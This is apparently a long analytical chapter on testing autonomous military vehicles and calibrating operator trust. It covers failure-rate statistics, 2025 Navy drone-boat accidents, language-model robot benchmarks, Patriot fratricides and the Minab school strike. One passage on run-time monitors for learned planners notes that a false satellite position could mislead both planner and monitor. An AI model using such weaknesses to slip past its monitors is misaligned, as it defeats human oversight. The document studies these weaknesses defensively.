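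*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a boat completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. The bound is 1 percent after 300 clean trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000. The boat's actual failure rate may be much lower. The 1 percent bound means only that a boat with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300 trials without a failure.

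Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

| Failures observed | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Trials to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A test range running four searches a day would need 75 days to complete 300 trials and 750 days to complete 3,000. Whether a 1 percent failure rate is acceptable depends on the task. A navy could tolerate one failed photograph in a hundred, but an armed drone that attacked the wrong boat once in a hundred missions would be unusable. Cummings's proposal to certify weapons that outperform people would therefore require the most trials for the decisions that can do the most harm.

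For a vehicle that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of trials, and *T* hours without a failure support a failure rate below 3/*T* per hour. DARPA designed its unmanned ship *Defiant* to operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention. Showing that such a ship fails less than once a year on average would take three years of running without a failure, or one year each for three identical ships. DARPA reports that *Defiant* added another 1,000 nautical miles of autonomous ocean travel by the end of September 2025, which would take about four days at 10 knots. Engineers then modified the ship over the winter and began acceptance trials of improved navigation and machinery software, so those four days are partly evidence about an earlier version.

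A team can also misuse the rule without meaning to, by restarting the count after every failure without fixing the cause. A boat that fails in exactly 1 percent of trials has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure, so a team that keeps restarting will eventually get such a run. Earlier failures belong in the total unless the team can show that it fixed their causes.

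### Why the conditions often fail

The calculation requires trials that are independent of one another and representative of future missions. Three hundred runs in the same bay on calm afternoons are closer to one repeated trial than to 300 independent ones.

An enemy makes it especially hard to arrange representative trials. Suppose the software mistakes a minelayer for a trawler whenever nets are piled on its deck, and only one minelayer in a thousand carries nets. The chance that 300 encounters with minelayers include no such boat is 0.999^300, or 74 percent, so the testers will probably miss the fault. Once the enemy discovers the fault, every minelayer will carry nets, and the failure rate will rise from 0.1 percent to 100 percent with no change to the software. Testers can look for such faults by having a team play the enemy and try to fool the vehicle. The results show what to fix,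 but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the team chose the trials for their difficulty.

Software changes also weaken the evidence from trials. Updating the robot boat's planner to cope with nets may alter how it treats buoys. Engineers usually rerun the old trials after an update to check that known problems have not come back. Finding new problems requires new trials, and a vehicle that gets new software every month may never keep the same version long enough to complete 3,000 of them.

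Demonstrations are the least representative trials, because their organisers choose the weather, brief the operators and leave out whatever might cause a failure. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, wrote in 2016 that almost anything is fairly easy to demonstrate if conditions are ideal enough, and that the difficult engineering lies in closing the gap between the demonstration and real use. He calls this Doyle's catch, after the control theorist John Doyle. A successful demonstration shows that the vehicle can do the task at least once, which is useful to know about a new idea but is almost no evidence of how often the vehicle will fail.

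### Drone boats in 2025

The US Navy encountered that gap in 2025. In April, according to David Jeans of Reuters, the unit that buys its small drone boats publicised a successful demonstration of software for vessels built by BlackSea Technologies, calling it "a major step forward". Over the next three months, drone boats failed in three naval exercises, each time in a different way.

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that in May, as the Navy was launching 30 drone boats running on software from Anduril, a defence company, the boats rejected their inputs and idled. According to the account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a common response to a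 fault, but whether it is safe depends on where the vehicle stops and what else is moving nearby. Trials also have to be independent of each other. For example, if one fault stopped all the boats, the launch counts as one trial of that fault rather than 30.

On 23 June, towboats were pulling several BlackSea drone boats out of a Californian harbour before a test. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy was off. One drone, running software from the defence company L3Harris, suddenly accelerated past its towboat and capsized it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post that reprints a passage of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, explains that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was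 still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side, and the towboat's captain could not take control of it. After the captain fell into the water, the drone turned back and sped towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third towboat picked up the first captain. The incident lasted three minutes, and nobody was seriously hurt.

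The Navy's first explanation was less specific. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. The Navy halted activity for a safety review and added procedures. According to Manson, engineers also fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee.

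The 80-metre rule is a sensible limit in open water, but a drone on a shorter tow rope cannot obey it, and each attempt pulls on the towboat. Successful trials at sea, however many, would not have revealed this conflict because it occurs only during towing. Towing is part of the launch, and the Defense Science Board found in 2012 that designers were neglecting that phase. The new button and display make it less likely that autonomy will start by accident, but neither lets a towboat's captain stop a drone once it has started, so a tester should still try that case.

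In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials worked on the software fault, a second drone boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had built one of the boats and its rival Saronic had built the other. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both this collision and the June accident came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can expose such faults before anyone is in the water. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris.

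Tests are meant to find failures, so a failure during a test does not by itself count against a programme. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the failures Reuters had documented at the company were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be true, but a buyer needs to know how many failures there were and in how many comparable trials. From three failures in 300 comparable trials, a buyer could infer that the failure rate is probably below about 2.6 percent, but could not infer a particular rate from hundreds of tests of different products under different conditions.

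### Learned components

If an ordinary program has a rule that keeps the robot boat 500 metres from a suspect, engineers can find that rule in the code and test it at 499 and 501 metres. A neural network that has learned to recognise minelayers from photographs contains no such rule. Two pictures that look alike to a person may get different labels, and nobody can list the borderline cases in advance. If most of the training pictures show boats at midday, the errors will cluster at dusk, and an average over all the trials can hide them.

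*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, guidance from the Pentagon's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, describes the methods and tools for assessing such systems as still emerging, and comprehensive testing as "challenging" for many AI components.

Engineers who favour run-time assurance reply that if a simple monitor enforces the limits, nobody has to prove the network correct. If a boat's learned planner proposes a course out of the permitted area in fewer than 1 percent of missions, and the monitor misses fewer than 0.1 percent of those proposals, the boat leaves the area in fewer than one mission in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 complete missions in which the boat never left the area. Testing the parts separately takes about 300 missions without a bad proposal from the planner and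 3,000 trials without a miss by the monitor, and many of those trials can run on a bench. Because both bounds must hold, confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90 percent.

This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the calculation is valid only if the 3,000 trials include the kinds of bad proposals the planner actually makes, under the conditions in which it makes them. It also fails if a false satellite position misleads both the planner and the monitor.

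Narrower limits also reduce what testers have to prove. If the boat may identify vessels only in daylight, testers do not have to establish how well it does so at dusk. The navy loses some hours of searching, and testers must check that the boat detects when daylight has gone, which it can do with a light meter.

Neither method settles whether a vessel is a minelayer, because no simple instrument measures hostile intent the way a monitor can measure the distance to a boundary. In the minelayer search, the operator makes that judgement with the software's help, so the two need to be tested together. Testers would have to show operators a realistic mixture of right and wrong labels and count how many of the wrong ones they approve.

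### Language models controlling robots

Large language models are now among the most capable learned components for controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) reports a test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model practised in five episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

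The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's headline score was higher, at 71.0, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. The number of successes is the relevant measure of reliability, since there is no value in only partly loading a missile or partly avoiding a ferry.

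The average also combines very different results across tasks. Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart, but in 31 of the other 70 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

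Even the perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability. The approximation 3/*n* is rough for ten trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. A robot that fails at the conveyor one time in five would still have an 11 percent chance of ten successes in a row. The test is well suited to comparing models and finding out what they cannot do, but it was not meant to certify anything. The new scenes are useful because a model that had only memorised its practice rooms would have done badly in them.

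Results on real robots are lower, though on different tasks. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF tested the same model on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. It averaged 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also managed to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. From those failures, the rule of three would have put the earlier models' success rate below about 2 percent. That bound did not predict how the new model would perform, and a clean safety record for one model would not predict the safety of its successor either.

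*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives reasons why good results in simulation may not carry over to real robots. It reports nearly perfect scores for the earlier model on several simulated benchmarks, partly because the researchers let the model study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one benchmark, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could notice a mistake and try again. On eight real robot set-ups, safety, mechanical limits and the need to act promptly kept the researchers from raising the success rate by allowing more time. Demonstrations were also expensive to collect. In a prototype test where the simulated world kept moving while the model deliberated, its observations could be out of date before it acted. A robot boat closing on a ferry has the same difficulty, and little time to correct a mistake.

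How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. The study of GPT-6-Astra likewise found that commands for where the hand should go worked better than commands for joint angles. Both results favour putting a slow, flexible planner above a fast controller. This division also suits testing because engineers can examine the controller separately.

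These abilities are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five benchmarks and found that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Any list of what these models cannot do will therefore probably go out of date quickly. But a system can meet the 80 percent threshold and fail one time in five, and none of these tests involved an enemy, a weapon or a vehicle at sea.

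### Test policy since 2012

In 2012 the Defense Science Board judged that the Pentagon's testers were poorly prepared for machines that make "non-scripted, but bounded, decisions". Their methods compared repeated measurements with a written specification, whereas an autonomous vehicle may reach its goal in several acceptable ways. The testers needed new skills in robotics and AI, better ways to measure the interaction between a vehicle and its operator, and instruments that work without satellite navigation. The Board recommended research on how to design test cases for systems whose responses vary, measure whether a system will interact with its supervisor as intended, and make the basis for its decisions more visible.

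Official documents since then describe progress on the same problems but do not show that anyone has solved them. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E was working with developers of autonomous vessels to identify the test facilities they needed and to develop test methods. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E still called on the department to recruit and train people in software engineering and AI, as the Board had 13 years earlier.

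GAO's December 2025 audit compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for urgent purchases and software reflected some of these practices, but those for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. The audit covered weapons in general, so it is indirect evidence about autonomy, but an autonomous vehicle whose software keeps changing needs repeated testing more than most weapons do.

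Independent oversight has meanwhile shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law did not require and to cut civilian staff. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites GAO, DOT&E's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. GAO (2026) found that the cuts limit how widely and deeply DOT&E can examine weapons. POGO, a watchdog group, reports that DOT&E has also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what earlier tests found. POGO considers the removal a likely breach of federal law.

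Fast-track purchases are a particular concern because they let the armed services field new technology sooner. Military Times (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but few were on its oversight list by February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the services could choose the fast track to avoid certain tests.

In a November 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon ordered less test oversight and streamlined requirements so that urgently needed weapons would reach troops sooner. The delays are real. GAO found that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. It also found that tests often get blamed for delays that began with unrealistic plans, because problems first become visible during testing. GAO proposes involving testers from the start, while a design is still cheap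 to change.

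## Helping operators trust the autonomy the right amount

Testing can measure how often the robot boat's software is right on average, but during the mission the operator has to decide whether to believe it about a particular vessel. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a machine only as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. An operator with calibrated trust readily accepts the software's labels at noon, when the camera works well, and examines them closely at dusk.

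### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and people often show one without the other. An operator may doubt the software but approve its plan anyway because three other vehicles are waiting. Another may trust it completely but check every label because standing orders require it. Barnes and colleagues place trust between a system's reliability and the operator's decision to use it. A trust questionnaire therefore can't show whether an operator relies on the software safely. Somebody has to watch what the operator does when the software is wrong.

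*Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's output when its performance doesn't justify it. For example, an operator who accepts a wrong label at dusk may send the armed drone after a fishing boat. *Under-use* means ignoring the machine, or redoing its work, when it would have helped. An operator who photographs every trawler again after the software has labelled it correctly loses search time.

### What an alert is worth

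Suppose the navy fears that the minelayer has already laid mines, and the robot boat's sonar examines 10,000 objects on the seabed. One in 100 is a mine. The software flags 95 percent of the mines and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Rocks, lobster pots and scrap | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

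Only 95 of the 590 alerts, about 16 percent, are right. The software is accurate, but harmless objects are so common that 5 percent of them far outnumber the mines. An operator who hears "95 percent accurate" and treats each alert as 95 percent certain is relying on the software far too much.

An operator who notices that five alerts in six are false, and starts dismissing them, makes the opposite mistake. An alert is still a good reason to look at an object, even though it isn't enough to conclude that the object is a mine. If each close look with a camera takes ten minutes, checking the 590 alerts takes 98 hours and finds 95 mines. Checking all 10,000 objects would take nearly 1,700 hours and find only five more.

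Whether a look is worthwhile depends on what a miss would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an object is real, *c* the cost of a look and *M* the cost of missing a real one. If a look always settles the matter, it pays when

*pM* > *c*, or *M* > *c*/*p*.

For a flagged object, *p* is 0.16, so a look is worthwhile if a miss would be worse than losing about an hour of the boat's time, enough for 6.2 looks. If the navy were searching for lost buoys worth half an hour each, the operator could reasonably ignore the alerts. Missing a mine is far worse, so every alert is worth checking. For an unflagged object, *p* is 5 in 9,410, so a look is worthwhile only if a miss would be worse than losing about 314 hours, enough for 1,900 looks. Missing a mine in a channel that passenger ferries have to use might be that bad, in which case the navy should check everything or close the channel.

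Engineers can also make the detector stricter. If a new setting finds 80 percent of the mines and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects, it gives 179 alerts, of which 45 percent are right. Operators would probably trust it more. But it saves 411 looks by missing 15 more mines, which is worthwhile only if missing a mine is less harmful than having to make about 27 more looks.

A second sensor with the same error rates would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. Of the 590 objects already flagged, it would flag about 90 mines and 25 other objects, so an object flagged by both sensors would be a mine 78 percent of the time. The second sensor adds nothing if both mistake the same lobster pots for mines.

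This assumes the operator has time to look. An operator who must shoot at once or hold fire should shoot only if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, where *F* is the harm from shooting at something innocent. If an alert has a 16 percent chance of being right, holding fire on a real threat would have to do more than five times as much harm as shooting at something innocent.

### The Patriot shootdowns

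US Army Patriot air-defence crews faced that kind of choice in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the ratio of friendly aircraft flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot units mistakenly fired on two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Even so, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

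Patriot's semi-automatic mode uses management by consent, and its automatic mode uses management by exception. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles left the Army confident in the automation. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

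The first shootdown came shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as a Royal Air Force Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The aircraft's identification system, which answers coded radio challenges from friendly forces, had a fault that the two airmen did not know about. Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, challenged it, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

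The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wide picture of the surrounding air traffic, and they had not received the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

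After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed the system to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

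Investigators found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all misidentified the jet (The Washington Post, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). The three groups' agreement would have been strong evidence if their errors were independent, but it was much weaker because their radars could interfere with one another.

In the British account, the crew themselves launched the missile at the Tornado, and the explanation of false radar tracks fits only the F/A-18 shootdown. People often retell both shootdowns as cases of a machine firing by itself at false tracks.

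### Why the veto gave little control

Accounts differ on how long the crews had. Cummings and colleagues give about 15 seconds for a veto in automatic mode. For the Tornado, Hawley's 2007 paper gives less than ten seconds and the British board about one minute. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the misclassification and the aircraft's destruction. The figures may differ partly because they measure different intervals, since the three minutes include the missile's flight. The British board's figure is the best supported for the Tornado because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

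The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training consisted largely of what the Army's investigators called "rote drills", with little practice in recognising false alarms. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. The crews could veto an engagement, but they had little reason to do so because they had not been warned about the fault and had no second source of information to check the screen against.

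The controls themselves made the F/A-18's loss more likely. Hawley describes the automatic mode as almost all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence a decision without taking over entirely. The standby order was meant to add such a point, but it depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, which mode each battery was in.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame individuals. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the Tornado's attackers had acted in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's faulty identification system, the flight routes and the crew's training. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, on the grounds that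 there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. The Defense Science Board found that the system's "largely automatic" operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war it was in, and recommended giving operators more control.

*Machine Failing* traces the accidents further back, to a development process in which operators were asked for their views only when the design was nearly finished. It also suggests that more experienced crews probably wouldn't have done much better, because there was so little time and information. That seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, given the board's finding about waiting. It is more persuasive for the F/A-18, because skill could not have removed the ghost from the screen.

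After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. Hawley judged that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths, so using it too little could also have led to harm.

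The Army later changed the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script, and that training was still too short. In his experience, an automated system operates in practice as a fully automatic one when its crew is poorly trained.

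More human control does not prevent every such error. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly measured the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported it descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. In December 2024 the captain of another cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, decided to fire on two US fighters, and the ship hit one. A data link had been down for about three hours that evening. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working. The Navy called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported.

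An organisation's habits and rules also affect how much its operators trust the autonomy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently.

### False alarms and misses

The Army Research Laboratory's RoboLeader experiments tested how people work with an agent that plans for a team of robots. In the first, *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), 30 people directed four or eight simulated robots while looking for insurgents and bombs. Those who had the agent's help with routes finished their missions about 13 percent sooner than those without it, but they did not find significantly more targets.

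RoboLeader's recommendations contained no deliberate errors in that experiment, but Chen and Barnes introduced some in a later one, published in *Human Factors* in 2012. The recommendations were right either 60 or 90 percent of the time, and the errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. The kind of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which required them to scan the screen. A single reliability figure is therefore not enough to predict how a team will perform.

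Operators learn to respond slowly or not at all when a system gives many false alarms, and to keep searching even without an alert when it has many misses. In a 2007 laboratory study, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms made people less willing to act on alerts and also less willing to trust that no alert meant no problem, whereas misses mainly reduced the second kind of trust.

Operators also differ in how well they work with imperfect aids. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, participants who reported poor control over their attention did better than others with an aid that gave many false alarms, and worse with one that missed many targets. They probably relied on the aid regardless of its faults, which helps when it flags nearly every target and hurts when it overlooks some. Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and decision aids should suit the individual.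 For the mine search, this supports choosing the detector's setting by how much harm a miss would do and then training each operator on that setting, instead of adjusting it until the operators feel comfortable.

### Showing the agent's plan, reasoning and uncertainty

Operators might rely on an agent more wisely if they could see how it reached its advice. Researchers at the laboratory divided *transparency* into levels. The first covers the agent's plan, the second its reasons, and the third the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is. In the minelayer search, the screen might show that the robot boat will inspect the northern vessel, that it chose that vessel because the vessel has stopped beside the shipping lane, and that the boat has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time.

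Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested these levels in a 2016 study of 30 people managing a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended one plan and offered another as a second choice. Every participant used three displays. The first showed only the plan, the second added the reasons for it, and the third also added the expected outcome and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants chose the right plan more often as the display became more transparent. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Because accuracy rose along with trust, the added trust was at least partly deserved.

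In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the rest of the third level. More transparency again improved decisions, but showing uncertainty could make people trust the agent less and find it less usable. The drop in trust isn't necessarily a fault, because showing uncertainty should somewhat lower people's trust in an agent that is often wrong.

More information did not always help, as Barnes and colleagues note in summarising a convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues. In the experiment, 60 people guided three vehicles while RoboLeader suggested route changes, about a third of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, another also saw a short reason for each, and a third saw the reason and further detail. Short reasons made participants better at rejecting bad suggestions, but with the extra detail, performance fell and over-reliance rose again.

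Studies of language models give more reason to doubt that explanations help people judge when to rely on a system. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

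The participants in both studies answered quiz-like questions rather than supervising vehicles, and had no training with the model. The difference in results may also come from what people could check. A convoy operator can compare a short reason with a map or a message from headquarters, but someone reading a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar subject has nothing to check it against. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this in five experiments, many using mazes, with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an error easier to spot, and did little when checking the explanation was as much work as solving the problem.

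A good display for the mine search would therefore put the sonar image beside the label, mark the part that triggered the alert and show how often similar alerts had been correct. A written argument that the object is a mine would probably make the operator more confident without improving the decision.

### Lost skill and late takeovers

Operators need to be able to correct the errors they spot, but heavy automation makes this harder by slowing takeovers and letting skills fade, some faster than others. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off the automation in stages. The pilots' handling of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. This is concerning for unmanned-vehicle operators, who do mainly that kind of work.

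A 2025 medical study is closer to the mine search because its subjects used a detector. Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced software that highlights such growths, and in 22.4 percent of patients examined without the software afterward. The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, but it suggests that experienced people can lose some of their searching skill within months.

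Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described what she called the automation conundrum in a 2017 review of several decades of research. The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and to take over successfully when they must. Improving the software therefore makes failures rarer but also makes each one harder to handle. If a robot boat fails once in 2,000 hours and an operator supervises it for 500 hours a year, that operator gets one real failure to practise on every four years.

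Onnasch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 when they pooled 18 experiments. Automation improved routine work but tended to worsen awareness and performance after a failure, especially once it moved from analysing information to choosing actions. But Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they did not find this trade-off when they tested nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. Trained professionals doing familiar work may compensate in ways that laboratory participants can't. The conundrum is best treated as a strong tendency that a unit should test for in its own crews.

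Practice in simulators is the usual remedy, but Hawley points out that the situations that most need a skilled human are also the hardest to simulate. Designers can help by making systems fail in ways that don't require a quick takeover. If a robot boat stops safely and waits, its operator has minutes to work out what happened, rather than the seconds available when it hands over control 50 metres from a ferry.

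### The Minab school strike

Over-reliance can also begin before any vehicle leaves. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab. The case concerns decision-support software, which helps people choose targets but does not steer or fire anything.

The destruction of the school and the deaths of many children are well established. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US air strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead differ. The site had once been classed as military, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

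The explanation of how the school became a target comes from press reports about an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, lists outdated intelligence and imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as factors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), also relaying US reporting, adds that American analysts noticed the site's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

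A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a human probably made the final decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence and had not released the results of an investigation that began in March. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished in late November.

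If the press reports are right, the staff and the company each assumed that someone else was checking the age of the data, and nobody was. That would be a form of over-reliance in which people trust software to do a task it was never built to do. Having a person make the final decision would not have caught the error, because that person would have seen the same outdated record. Explaining the software's reasoning would not have helped much either. It might have helped to show, beside each target, the date when someone last confirmed what the building was.

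It is harder to say how much the AI contributed, because outdated records can lead to deadly strikes without it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on databases that did not show its current location, and no AI was involved. To show that over-reliance on Maven made the difference, the inquiry would have to establish which checks people used to make by hand, whether they stopped making them because of the software, and whether those checks would have found the 2019 note.

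### What a unit can track

A unit can't measure calibrated trust directly, but it can record whether its operators' behaviour follows the software's performance.

| What to record | How | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that prove real, by light and sea state | Log the result of every close look | The share differs from what operators were taught |
| Objects the software misses | Lay dummy mines in the search area | Misses cluster in one condition |
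| Wrong proposals that operators accept | Plant known errors in exercises | Acceptance rises after a long good spell |
| Right proposals that operators reject | Compare rejections with later evidence | Operators redo work the software does well |
| Time from proposal to approval | Take it from the system's log | Approvals come faster than anyone could study the evidence |
| Takeovers | Run unannounced drills | The takeover lasts longer than the vehicle can wait |
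| Knowledge of the current mode | Ask what the vehicle will do if nobody answers | Operators give different answers |
| Age of the data behind a target | Show the date of the last human check | Nobody can say who made it |

Dummy mines are a better test of whether the software misses mines than a random sample of the objects it ignored. Only about one in 1,900 of those objects is a real mine, so a sample of 300 would contain none 85 percent of the time.

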